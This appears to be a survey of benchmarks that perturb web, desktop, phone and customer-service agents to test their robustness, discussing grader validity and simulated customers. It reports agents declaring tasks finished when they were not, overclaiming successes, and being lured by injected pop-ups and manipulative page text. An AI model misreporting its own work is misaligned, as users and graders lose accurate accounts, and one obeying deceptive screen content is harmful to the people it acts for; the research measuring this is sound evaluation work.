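The software that controls the browser also affects results. When Kara and colleagues delayed the scripts that make pages interactive, agents using Playwright did noticeably worse once delays exceeded five seconds. WebVoyager's agent, which uses Selenium, coped with delays of up to 30 seconds. Some failures that look like the agent's may therefore occur because the browser tool doesn't wait long enough.

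As a control, the researchers ran every benchmark through the proxy without faults. Scores matched those from runs without the proxy, although tasks took about 10% longer.

They also added a pop-up to REAL that offered free bitcoin and led to an unrelated site. GPT-4o clicked it in 109 of the 112 tasks. This test measures resistance to deception more than recovery from a fault, because the researchers preferred that the agent stop and report the task as infeasible.

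### Pages that falsely report success

Agents newer than GPT-4o still struggle when a fault produces no visible error, though they may well reload a failed page without being told. Yin and colleagues compared clean and changed versions of 519 tasks on seven imitations of services such as Gmail and Amazon. Six recent agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 17.9 to 27.6 points lower on the changed versions.

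One common change makes the site confirm an action that it hasn't carried out. In a shopping task, the Gemini agent, which had passed the clean version, submitted a product return, received a false confirmation and stopped without checking the order. Agents failed 70% of runs with this kind of change, although reloading the relevant page would have revealed the problem.

In 75% of the failures that the researchers classified for these agents across all the perturbations, the agent declared the task finished while a required change was missing. *StressWeb* similarly found that agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. A grader that relied on the agent's own report would miss many of these failures.

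These results also make it harder to compare text and visual input. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 72.1% to 44.5% with text input and from 28.1% to 13.1% with screenshots alone. The screenshot agent lost fewer points but a larger share of its score, 53% compared with 38%. It also used a different scaffold, so the difference can't be attributed to the input alone.

People's pass rate also fell. On 140 of the tasks, it dropped from 76.4% to 66.4% on the first attempt and from 80.7% to 75.0% when they immediately repeated the same task. Some of the changes evidently make tasks harder for anyone, though much less so than for the agents.

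### Changing prices and products

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) changed the content of WebArena's shop. The agent sees two similar products and puts one in the cart. Their software edits the page before the agent reads it, for example by making the two prices equal or adding "This product is a best seller!"

Adding a line of this kind raised the probability of choosing the product by 37.2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 9.9 points for people. When the two products had the same rating and price, the effect on Claude was 55.9 points. Neither product is the correct answer, so the experiment measures how easily an agent is swayed and gives no success rate to compare with WebArena's.

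The edits also change only what the agent sees. The shop's database keeps the original price, so the two prices would conflict if the agent went on to pay. Cherep and colleagues avoid this by ending each trial once a product is in the cart. A variant that measures task success would need to change the price in the database too.

An example from Yin and colleagues shows how a data change can make a grader unfair. The task is to add the cheapest item in the electronics category to the cart. The variant adds three cables at $7.99, the same price as the original cheapest item. All four now satisfy the request, but the grader accepts only the original. The request gives no reason to prefer that item, though the researchers argue that the product details distinguish it from the others.

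Such near-duplicates are the most common change in the benchmark, so if other tasks have the same flaw, it could account for part of the overall drop. Practice halved people's overall loss, but on the group of changes that includes most near-duplicates, their loss rose from 13.3 points on the first attempt to 15.6 on the second. This would be expected if some answers depended on luck, although the group had only about 45 tasks.

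### Altering an old benchmark or building new sites

Kara et al. and He et al. altered established benchmarks, so their results directly concern tasks that other researchers use. However, this approach gives researchers less control. WebArena's sites are large applications, and its copy of Wikipedia alone takes up 89 GB, so it's much easier to change the traffic or page attributes than to redesign the interface six times. WebVoyager's live sites may also change between the clean run and the perturbed one. The altered benchmarks also keep any mistakes in the original tasks and graders.

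TimeWarp, StressWeb, WebPageBench and the benchmark by Yin and colleagues use purpose-built sites, though TimeWarp's shop runs on borrowed software. Their designers can change almost anything and keep the grader consistent, as OpenApps does for everyday apps. But a lower score after perturbation on a new site doesn't show whether an agent's WebArena score depends on having seen WebArena, because the unperturbed version of the site is also new.

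Agents can still benefit from familiarity on new sites. For example, an agent that knows Gmail has an advantage on a copy of Gmail. Emelyanov and colleagues try to limit this advantage by removing brand names from their sites and replacing the book titles and author names in their bookshop.

The WebArena experiments don't test memorization well either. An error page interrupts an agent whether or not it remembers the task. Shuffling attributes can make a memorized id useless, but the agent can still use a remembered answer or page address. A stronger test would change the records that determine WebArena's answers, such as order totals, and check whether agents still give the old answers.

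## Desktop and app benchmarks: changing appearance, stored content and background activity

A web agent works inside a browser, but an agent that controls a whole desktop also has to deal with whatever else is on the screen. Other programs open windows and send notifications, and the user may have changed the theme, zoom level or language. A benchmark designer can vary all of this without changing the task, provided the grader doesn't depend on it.

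### How OSWorld prepares and grades a task

One OSWorld task asks the agent, in casual language, to make Bing the browser's main search engine. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, describe how the benchmark sets up its tasks:

1. It starts a virtual machine and restores a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the machine's initial state.
2. It downloads and opens the files and programs that the task needs.
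3. It runs any extra commands, such as opening a particular website in the browser.

The agent then works from screenshots, an accessibility tree or both, and acts through the mouse and keyboard. It can also wait, or declare the task finished or impossible. Afterwards, a getter function collects the evidence, such as a modified file or the text in a window, and an evaluator function checks whether that evidence satisfies the task. For the Bing task, the getter only has to retrieve the browser's search setting.

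A change therefore leaves the grader valid if it doesn't affect anything the getter reads. New wallpaper, a notification or a second open program doesn't change the search setting. Translating the desktop into German doesn't change it either, but could break a getter that reads the text in a window. A background program that edits and saves a spreadsheet could invalidate the grading of any task about that spreadsheet.

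The reset has to be reliable too, or a grading error could look like an effect of the perturbation. *ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) removed 13 of 368 OSWorld tasks because the evaluators gave inconsistent results after the machine returned to its snapshot. It removed another 55 that needed sites reachable only through an authenticated proxy. Of these 68 tasks, 59 involved Chrome or several applications at once, so the remaining 300 lean more towards office and other local software.

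### Background activity that leaves the task alone

Those 300 tasks form OSWorld-Noisy, where the noise imitates a second person using the same computer for something else. Zhou and colleagues wrote 153 generators that each run a short, visible event. Of these, 45 imitate work in another application, such as typing notes or browsing folders, and 99 produce notifications, dialogs and similar interruptions. The other nine interfere with the agent's work, for example by moving its window or partly covering it.

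Three rules are meant to keep every task solvable:

- The noise never sends keystrokes or clicks to a window that it didn't open and focus itself.
- It never touches files that the evaluator refers to.
- The agent can recover from it with a few ordinary actions.

The researchers evaluated the models only on 24 generators kept out of training. Each task gets one interruption, at the same fixed moment for every model. They tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model built to operate graphical interfaces, and four further-trained versions of it. ARPO is a reinforcement-learning method, while ENVS, the researchers' own method, trains the model to imitate successful runs found by search.

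| Model | Clean | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| ARPO, trained without noise | 26.7% | 23.7% |
| ARPO, trained with noise | 22.3% | 21.7% |
| ENVS, trained without noise | 30.3% | 28.3% |
| ENVS, trained with noise | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The largest drop, 3.0 points, amounts to nine tasks. However, the researchers count a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, which can hide much of the effect of noise. If noise cut an agent's chance of succeeding on a single attempt from 40% to 20%, its chance of at least one success in eight would fall only from 98% to 83%.

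The third rule also doesn't guarantee that a task stays solvable. Agents have 15 steps, and an interruption can take up to three of them. The researchers time each event to leave room for recovery, but a task that needs 13 steps without interruptions could still exceed the limit.

### Stronger corruptions of the same tasks

AgentHijack applies nine kinds of corruption to all 369 OSWorld tasks, which gives 3,321 variants. Some corruptions change what the agent sees, some interfere while it works, and others put the machine in a faulty state from the start. Researchers can adjust each one, for instance by editing a pop-up's text or choosing the step at which an accidental click occurs. Sun and colleagues tested nine models, and all nine scored lower on average with corruption. These are the results for three of them:

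| Corruption | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| Pop-ups | 10.3% | 15.5% | 1.9% |
| Changed screen resolution | 11.7% | 14.3% | 6.4% |
| Stray marks on the screen | 23.3% | 20.4% | 9.5% |
| Subtitles across the screen | 22.8% | 19.3% | 10.3% |
| Overlapping windows | 19.3% | 18.9% | 5.8% |
| Accidental click | 22.5% | 14.4% | 7.5% |
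| Minimised application | 20.8% | 15.2% | 8.3% |
| Network error | 22.0% | 19.8% | 7.5% |
| Login verification | 10.5% | 9.4% | 6.6% |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B averaged 18.1% over the nine corruptions (the published average of 18.7% includes the clean score). Pop-ups, changed resolution and login verification account for about three-quarters of its total loss. The larger UI-TARS model handled pop-ups better, but an accidental click lowered its score by 7.9 points, compared with only 1.7 for the smaller model.

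The same small model lost an average of a quarter of its clean score here, but only about a tenth on OSWorld-Noisy. The eight attempts probably explain some of the difference. The corruptions here are also harsher, because an agent can dismiss a notification but may have to work at an unfamiliar resolution for the entire task.

When Sun and colleagues read individual runs, they found UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicking on pop-ups even when its target was fully visible. After an accidental click opened a menu, the model focused on the menu and didn't return to its task. When a window disappeared, it attributed the disappearance to its own previous action.

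Some of these conditions are not ordinary faults that an agent should overcome. The paper's example pop-up reads "Please click: (1480, 361)", which is closer to an attempt at deception than to a message from a chat program. The login screen may require a password that the agent doesn't have. The agent should then report the problem, but a grader that checks only for the original outcome gives no credit for doing so. The network error did little harm, presumably because many of the tasks these models can solve use only local programs.

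Sun and colleagues also trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B further and built an agent that uses the resulting model in two roles. The model first acts as an "onlooker", checking the machine before work begins, and then carries out the task. Under login verification, this agent scored about 20%, compared with 10.5% for the base model. Some of the gain may come from removing the corruption, because the onlooker can request that the environment be set up again when it finds an error.

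These models solved at most a quarter of the clean tasks, and several solved only about 4%, so their scores had little room to fall. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.6% on OSWorld in D'Oro and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, and a model at that level might respond quite differently to the same corruptions.

### How a small change of scale can ruin a long task

*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tests single clicks, which may help explain why a new resolution can halve an agent's score. The model receives a screenshot of a web page and an instruction, and it succeeds if it clicks inside the right element. The 390 test items come from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks. Each item appears in four versions: the original, one with a new visual style and shuffled elements, one at 70% zoom, and one with smaller text.

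The researchers tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B, its base model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and GTA1-7B, which was further trained from UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Zooming out lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 7.9 percentage points. On instructions that named the target directly, it lowered UI-TARS-1.5-7B's accuracy from 91.0% to 84.9%.

Such errors add up over a task. If a task takes ten clicks and the agent can't recover from a miss, 91.0% accuracy per click gives a 39% chance of getting all ten right, and 84.9% accuracy gives a 19% chance. A modest loss of precision could therefore be enough to halve a score, although real agents can often correct a bad click and AgentHijack's resolution change isn't the same as browser zoom.

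Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized where elements tend to be at a fixed scale, since they saw models click on whatever now occupied the target's old position. But the zoom also shrinks each target to about half its area, so a click that is off by the same number of pixels is more likely to miss. Testing enlarged pages as well would help separate the two explanations, because targets would move but get bigger.

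Restyling changed the outcome of about 15% of predictions, but an average score would hide this because the changes nearly cancelled out. Across all models and settings, 378 correct clicks became wrong and 320 wrong clicks became correct.

Accuracy dropped most when the instruction was changed to describe the target by its position, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'", falling by 27 to 56 points. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored lowest, at 35.0%, ten points below the model it was built from, even though its extra training had made it better at direct instructions. Finding the button above "Email" takes an extra step of spatial reasoning, so this drop mostly reflects a missing skill and shouldn't count as sensitivity to wording.

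### The same model in different frameworks

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven agent frameworks. Six ran GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, ran Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmark has 172 tasks on saved copies of real websites and 35 in open-source Android apps, with 42 kinds of noise. Two of the frameworks control a full Linux desktop, but their tasks also take place on web pages. Each agent had ten steps and three attempts per task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

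Every framework did worse with noise. Self-Operating Computer, which works from screenshots, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and WebVoyager fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. On the 35 phone tasks, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent both scored 40.0% without noise. With noise, Mobile-Agent-E fell to 25.7%, a loss of five tasks, and AppAgent fell to 8.6%, a loss of eleven. Both used the same model, so the difference must come from the frameworks or from chance.

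| Kind of noise | Example | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | An incoming call interrupts the task | 35.3% |
| Logical | Labels or content mislead the agent | 26.7% |
| Behavioural | A control responds in an unexpected way | 23.1% |
| Visual | An overlay covers part of the screen | 16.0% |

Success fell to zero under incoming calls and notification banners, but each kind of noise has only about five tasks, so results for individual kinds are weak evidence. The average drop also mixes robustness with resistance to deception, because the noise includes fake search bars and misleading video thumbnails.

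The researchers also measured the share of runs in which the agent avoided actions they had marked as unsafe for the task. This share fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for Claude Computer Use and from 100% to 54.3% for AppAgent. Some of the drop may occur because a deceptive button makes a mistake possible that isn't possible on the clean page.

OSWorld uses a program to inspect the final state, whereas RealGUINoise has GPT-5.5 judge each run from the recorded actions and screenshots, so the same method can cover websites and phones. In a pilot study, GPT-5.5's verdicts on task completion matched human verdicts 94% of the time. This agreement is good, but an error rate of nearly 6% isn't negligible when the smallest relative drop is 13.8%.

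### Variation within one version and across versions

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an agent's success varies across equally legitimate versions of an app, because in practice no version of a calendar is the normal one and some users have always had a dark theme. The studies above all treat the clean version as normal and everything else as a disturbance.

One benchmark consists of six simple apps: a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor. Text files control each app's appearance and content. The grader compares the app's entire state with the target state, so an agent that adds the right event but deletes another one fails. The grader never reads the screen, so changing the font or translating the labels doesn't affect grading.

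The main experiment uses 15 short tasks, such as adding "Buy milk" to the to-do list, in eight versions. One is the default, three change the appearance (a dark theme, black and white, and a hard-to-read font), and four change the content (German text, and descriptions that are long, misleading or adversarial). The researchers ran seven agents more than 10,000 times in total. Kimi-VL, a small open model, averaged 63% success in the version where it did best and 4% in the one where it did worst.

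Those two averages leave out tasks that the agent never solved in any version. Kimi-VL solved only about a third of the 15 tasks in the default version, so the exclusion greatly affects the gap in percentage points.

To measure reliability, Ullrich and colleagues score each run 1 for success or 0 for failure and calculate the standard deviation for each task, both within a fixed version and across the runs from all versions. If an agent always adds the event in the default theme and never does in the dark one, its standard deviation is 0 within each version, so it looks perfectly reliable, but 0.5 across the two.

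The deviation across versions was larger for every agent, and more than twice as large for Kimi-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS. Some increase is a matter of arithmetic. With equal numbers of runs,

overall variance = average variance within versions + variance of the versions' success rates,

and the last term can't be negative. The size of the increase is what counts. If the deviation doubles, the variance quadruples, so roughly three-quarters of it comes from differences between versions. Small samples inflate that share, however. An agent that succeeds half the time will get the same result in three runs out of three about one time in four, and its deviation within that version will then be zero.

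Which version lowers performance most depends on the agent, as with the web redesigns in the previous section. UI-TARS, which sees only screenshots, did worst with the dark theme. It completed the task of removing a saved place from the map in 93% of runs in the default version but in none with the dark theme. Kimi-VL did worst with German and with adversarial text.

Some changes even helped. Qwen2.5-VL opened the requested page in 6% of runs in the default version, 90% with long descriptions and 100% with misleading ones. The researchers don't explain this, and it's hard to see why misleading text would make navigation easier. Comparing the default with only one of these versions would have led to a very different conclusion about the agent.

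The two strongest agents were steadier on average but not on every task. When asked to forward a message, GPT-4o succeeded between 0% and 43% of the time, depending on the version, and Claude Sonnet 4 between 20% and 100%. These are the widest ranges, and each percentage seems to be based on only a few runs, so chance probably explains part of the spread.

### When the user's own content is what varies

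Two people with the same phone and theme still see different screens, because their apps contain different orders, chats and posts. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026) describes an agent that had to check the delivery status of an order but tapped the shop's name, which was specific to that user, instead of "Track package".

Their pipeline, PAIR, creates this kind of variation on purpose:

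1. It takes a user profile and keeps the preferences that are relevant to a given app.
2. It scores the app's available content by how well it matches those preferences.
3. It loads the best matches into the app's stored data, and the app displays them in its usual layout.

Some tasks have the same target for every user, so only the surrounding content differs. Others have a personal target, such as a post from the user's own feed. The request and the correct answer then have to change too, so the grader needs a new target for each user.

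In tests of six open models, the gap in success between the best-served and worst-served user varied by model and was as large as 9.3 points.

| Model | Tasks completed | Completed for every user |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone 9B | 53.7% | 21.7% |
| MAI-UI 8B | 53.4% | 25.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-Think 8B | 49.5% | 16.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B | 48.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 47.6% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 47.5% | 22.5% |

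The last column can't be attributed to personal content alone, because an agent will also fail some repeated attempts at the same task for a single user, as GPT-4o did on τ-bench. Running each task several times for one user would show how much of the gap comes from this inconsistency.

Park and colleagues also split each task into subgoals. Agents' subgoal completion rate was 7.0 to 15.4 points lower on screens with user-specific content than on screens that look the same for everyone. The gap was 8.8 to 22.0 points when the target itself was user-specific. Agents often picked the wrong item from the user's content, especially when they had to navigate further before the right one appeared. But choosing one post from a long feed may be harder in itself than pressing a shared menu button, so the comparison between users is better evidence about personalization than the comparison between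 screens.

Higher average success didn't always bring more consistency across users. Training Qwen3-VL 8B on example runs raised its overall success from 47.5% to 55.1% but lowered the share of tasks it completed for every user from 22.5% to 20.0%. Further training that rewarded success on the user-specific screens raised the two figures to 64.5% and 27.5%, measured on users the model had not seen in training.

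## Customer-service benchmarks: changing policies, records and simulated users

Coding, web and desktop agents mostly work alone once they have their instructions. A customer-service agent has to find out through conversation what the customer wants and check each request against the company's written rules. A benchmark designer can therefore also vary the rules and the customer.

### The parts of τ-bench

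In τ-bench, the shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent reads and changes these records only through tools, 15 in the shop and 13 at the airline.

A policy document in the agent's prompt sets out the company's rules. The tools enforce some of them, for example by returning an error when a payment method is not in the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the document, such as the airline's baggage allowance, which depends on membership and cabin class. The agent has to work out how many bags to charge for.

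The model that plays the customer has a private instruction with the customer's identity, goal and preferences. It sees the agent's messages but not the agent's tool calls. The agent can take at most 30 actions. The grader compares the database with the expected end state and checks that the agent's replies contain any figures the customer needed.

### One refund under different conditions

Yao and colleagues give the example of a shop customer, Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't do both, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the agent should process the return and tell her both amounts.

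| Change | Correct outcome | Expected end state |
|---|---|---|
| Mei is talkative, not brief | Return the bottle | Unchanged |
| The bottle cost $60.00 | Return the bottle | Same return, new price in the record; the reply must contain 60.00 |
| The bottle cost $34.04 | Exchange the bed and chair | Exchange recorded, no return |
| Policy bars returns of bottles | Exchange the bed and chair | Exchange recorded, no return |
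| Policy allows a return and an exchange | Do both | Both recorded |

The last change also requires new code. A return changes the order's status to "return requested", and the exchange tool rejects any order whose status isn't "delivered", so editing only the policy text would create an impossible task.

The tools are deterministic, so the designer can compute a new end state as follows:

1. Edit the policy or the starting database.
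2. Decide again which write actions are correct.
3. Run those actions on a fresh copy of the database and save the result.
4. Update the figures that the agent must mention.
5. Check that only one outcome is correct. If the bottle cost exactly $41.64, for instance, the return and the exchange would save the same amount and either would be right.

For the last step, Yao and colleagues ran each of the original shop tasks more than 40 times and inspected the ones the agent rarely or never solved.

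A customer's behavior can also affect the correct outcome. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) has 132 customer-service cases, and in five of them the correct outcome depends on whether the customer keeps pushing. In another 12, the customer misremembers a fact and the record contradicts them. Making the customer more persistent would not affect Mei's refund, but it could change the correct outcome in those five cases.

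### Does the agent read the policy?

A new rule can reverse the correct decision even when the facts stay the same. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a case from SOP-Bench in which the agent reviews an account for referral abuse. The "no violation" category has four points and "misleading ad copy" has three. Under the original rule, the category with the most points wins, so the agent should take no action. An amended rule gives priority to categories that call for closing the account, such as "misleading ad copy", so the agent should close it.

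The benchmark's stored answer was closure, but the original rule leads to no action. The amendment changed the policy so that closure became correct, and left the stored answer as it was. The audit correctly calls this a new policy rather than a corrected answer.

Reversals like this could show whether an agent reads the policy or follows habit. Yao and colleagues ran a simpler test in which they removed the policy. GPT-4o's score fell from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop and from 33.2% to 10.8% at the airline. They suggest that the shop's rules are close to common sense, so most of the agent's successes there may not have depended on the policy. But an agent that reads a rule takes the same action as one that guesses it correctly, so removing the policy can't distinguish the two.

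If the policy barred returns of bottles, an agent that reads it would exchange the bed and chair, while one that relies on habit would try to return the bottle. The grader should also check for the old end state and report it separately from other failures. The return tool must still accept the bottle, or an error message will reveal the new rule.

An agent that produces the old outcome after a policy change may have memorized τ-bench, or it may assume that shops accept returns. Changing an arbitrary number, such as a baggage allowance, makes the second explanation less likely. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) uses company-specific thresholds and deadlines so that agents can't rely on general knowledge of airlines. Another part of the benchmark keeps 17 rules and their support tickets fixed and varies how, where or whether the policy text appears. This tests whether agents can find a rule, but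 not whether they follow a changed one.

*Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) comes closer to testing that. The researchers train a model on a policy, then tell it in the prompt that certain parts have changed. Because they know what the model learned, they can more easily interpret an answer based on the old rule. AgentPerturb's edits to written procedures can't be used this way because they leave the correct answer unchanged. None of these experiments compares agents on τ-bench before and after a rule reversal.

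Agents sometimes never open the relevant policy. Across 6,750 runs on the healthcare tasks of *CHI-Bench* (2026), agents consulted an average of only 29.3% of the policies they needed. The average was 18.5% in runs that failed because the agent broke a policy, but 66.4% in runs that failed because the agent made something up. These two kinds of failure need different fixes. τ-bench puts the whole policy in the prompt, so it's impossible to tell from its logs which rules an agent consulted.

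### The same records in a new format

A designer can also change how records look without changing their content. Rabanser and colleagues defined three strengths of this kind of change for the airline:

| Strength | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Naming style of fields and parameters | flight_number becomes flightNumber |
| Medium | Also formats of dates, times and status values, plus an extra layer around each response | 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM |
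| Severe | Also abbreviations, restructured responses and irrelevant content | basic_economy becomes Y |

A wrapper translates the agent's calls back to the original tool and parameter names, so the expected end state stays the same. The next section covers renaming in general.

The main experiment used only the medium level. Most of the 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had an environment-robustness ratio close to 1, so the test hardly separated them. The severe level might have revealed more, since at that level an agent has to work out that "Y" means basic economy. The researchers acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what agents meet in deployment.

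Capping the ratio of perturbed to clean score at 1 hides gains and also distorts averages. Suppose an agent solves 13 of the 26 clean airline tasks, and the new format has no effect on it. By chance, it solves 11 tasks in one perturbed run and 15 in another. The uncapped ratios are 0.85 and 1.15, which average 1. With the cap, the second ratio becomes 1 and the average falls to 0.92, which looks like a small loss of robustness.

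The cap also hides ratios well above 1, which suggest that the clean run scored low by chance or that the change made the tasks easier. Publishing both scores alongside the ratio would avoid these problems.

Most models also handled tool faults well, but the test seems to have been easy. The software injects a fault into 20% of calls, then retries up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. If it ran as the published pseudocode describes, all three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent sees an error on only about 2% of its calls. In a task with ten calls, it would see no errors about four times out of five.

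Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each request in five ways, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments, and told the simulated customer to write in the same style. Most leading models' performance dropped little on τ-bench, but some models' performance dropped much more on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. The researchers suggest this is because a reworded request on τ-bench still leads to a small set of valid tool calls, while a slight misreading on GAIA can send the agent on a different search.

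### AgentNoiseBench: noise designed to cause failures

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much larger drops. It used τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the customer can also operate tools, and VitaBench, which covers services such as food delivery and travel.

In the experiments, a language model rewrites what the agent receives during the run. With user noise, the customer's messages are ambiguous, contradictory, off topic or padded with irrelevant details, or the customer tests the limits of the agent's knowledge. Tool noise includes failures, missing data and false or misleading information.

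The researchers tuned the prompt for this model to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, while keeping the tasks solvable. They then used the same prompt for every model. These are some of the results on τ²-bench:

| Model | Clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, thinking | 87% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 81% | 72% | 61% |
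| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, thinking | 73% | 65% | 57% |
| o3 | 70% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 50% | 30% |
| Average of all 25 configurations | 64% | 56% | 42% |

Qwen3-Max had the highest clean score but scored below three other models in the table under tool noise. o3 lost less than average under both kinds of noise. If o3 was the reference agent, this is surprising, because the noise should have matched its weaknesses more closely than those of the other models.

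The average score under tool noise was only about two-thirds of the clean score, whereas the Princeton ratios were close to 1. The two results don't conflict. Rabanser and colleagues reformatted true information and injected faults that mostly cleared up, while Wang and colleagues could feed the agent false information and chose their prompt for how much it lowered scores. The size of the drop they found is therefore weak evidence of how agents would cope with ordinary faults.

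The prompt was the same for every model, but the noise varied because the generator responds to each conversation as it develops. One agent may therefore have received harder messages than another.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models of every family are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. Their results support this on τ²-bench but only weakly on VitaBench, where the average score fell from 41% to 32% with tool noise and to 33% with user noise. Eleven of the 25 configurations on VitaBench scored no higher with user noise than with tool noise.

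### Angry, impatient and vague customers

Another approach is to change the customer's character from the start. *ECom-Bench* (2025), a separate benchmark for online shopping support, tested simulated customers with all eight combinations of calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague. Qwen-Max simulated the customer and GPT-4o was the agent.

GPT-4o scored 58.3% with calm, patient and clear customers. Anger alone lowered the score to 55.0%, impatience to 48.1% and vagueness to 45.0%. With all three traits, the score was 40.0%, and the chance of solving the same task three times in a row fell from 30% to 10%. The researchers used only 20 tasks and picked them because the customer's character mattered, so the effect on a typical task is probably smaller. If a vague customer leaves out details that the agent needs, the score also reflects missing information as well as the customer's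 manner.

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) tested agents with simulated difficult customers in 157 τ-bench scenarios, with four trials each. Some customers asked for services that the agent had no tool for, some kept changing the subject, and others got angry about delays. When customers changed the subject, agents more often left out a necessary tool call.

Part of this effect came from the step limit. Customers complained when the agent ignored their small talk, and GPT-4.1-nano, which handled small talk badly, often ran out of its 30 steps. All the models apologized far more often with impatient customers.

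### How much depends on who plays the customer

A model that plays the customer doesn't always follow its instructions, so a drop in score may come from the simulator rather than the agent. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how well simulated customers followed instructions on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family. GPT-5.5 was always the agent, and seven models each played the customer. Claude Opus 4.8 checked whether each customer had followed its private instruction and the benchmark's general rules.

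| Model playing the customer | GPT-5.5's score | Customer followed all instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 31B | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 26B | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4% | 59.9% |

Changing only the simulator moved the agent's average score by 15.2 points, about twice the average effect of AgentNoiseBench's user noise on τ²-bench. On the shop tasks, scores ranged over almost 30 points. Each model ran each task only once, but chance alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

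The simulated customers' most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it. This hardly affected the score, but agents made about one fewer tool call in the conversations they completed successfully, so they passed an easier test. When customers abandoned or changed their goal, the agents' success rate fell by an average of 51.5 points.

Giving the simulated customer a new personality could easily cause such violations. If an instruction to be impatient makes the simulator hang up before confirming a refund, the agent fails a task it may have handled correctly. The designer should therefore use the same model to simulate the customer in both versions and check how well it follows its instructions in each. The automatic check isn't enough, because in the telecom tasks it missed many of the cases in which the customer failed to carry out a required action.

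*τ-Knowledge* (2026) reports much more reliable simulators. Two annotators examined 194 conversations and found only four with simulator errors that could prevent success. Jain and Sandhu found a violation in 24.4% of successful conversations. Most of this difference probably comes from the criteria. *τ-Knowledge* counts only errors that could make a correct agent fail, so it would not count a simulated user volunteering a phone number early.

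A simulator that follows its instructions may still not behave like a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. It scored higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o playing the customer. GPT-4o was also polite three times as often. In one task, a person needed eight turns to return an air purifier because he gave the agent his details bit by bit, while the simulator finished in three.

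The participants were also playing a role, and τ-bench accepts only one outcome per task, so a participant who forgot a preference in the instruction could make the agent fail. The researchers removed conversations in which participants followed the instructions poorly, but some of the gap may still come from human error.

Telling a simulated user to act more like a person made it less realistic overall in a test by Zhou and colleagues. They prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and revealed less at the start, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its resemblance to human customers fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Tests that rely on a persona prompt are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would treat real impatient customers.

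Changing the simulator may not change the ranking of agents, if it raises or lowers all their scores by similar amounts. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven agents could resist attacks during VitaBench tasks. Repeating the food-delivery tests with Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-4.1 as the customer changed the ranking only slightly.

This evidence is reassuring but limited. It ranks agents by attack success rather than task completion, and covers only one domain and two capable simulators. The agents' average attack success rates also ranged from 25% to 60%, and widely spaced scores are less likely to change order. Jain and Sandhu tested only one agent, so their results can't settle the question. Even if the ranking were stable, score drops would not be comparable between a study that used a cooperative customer and one that used a difficult customer.

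### Faults in the original tasks

Some of τ-bench's tasks and checks were faulty before anyone perturbed them. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that these make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that does nothing passes all of them, so it scores 38% on the airline tasks, more than the GPT-4o agent's 35%.

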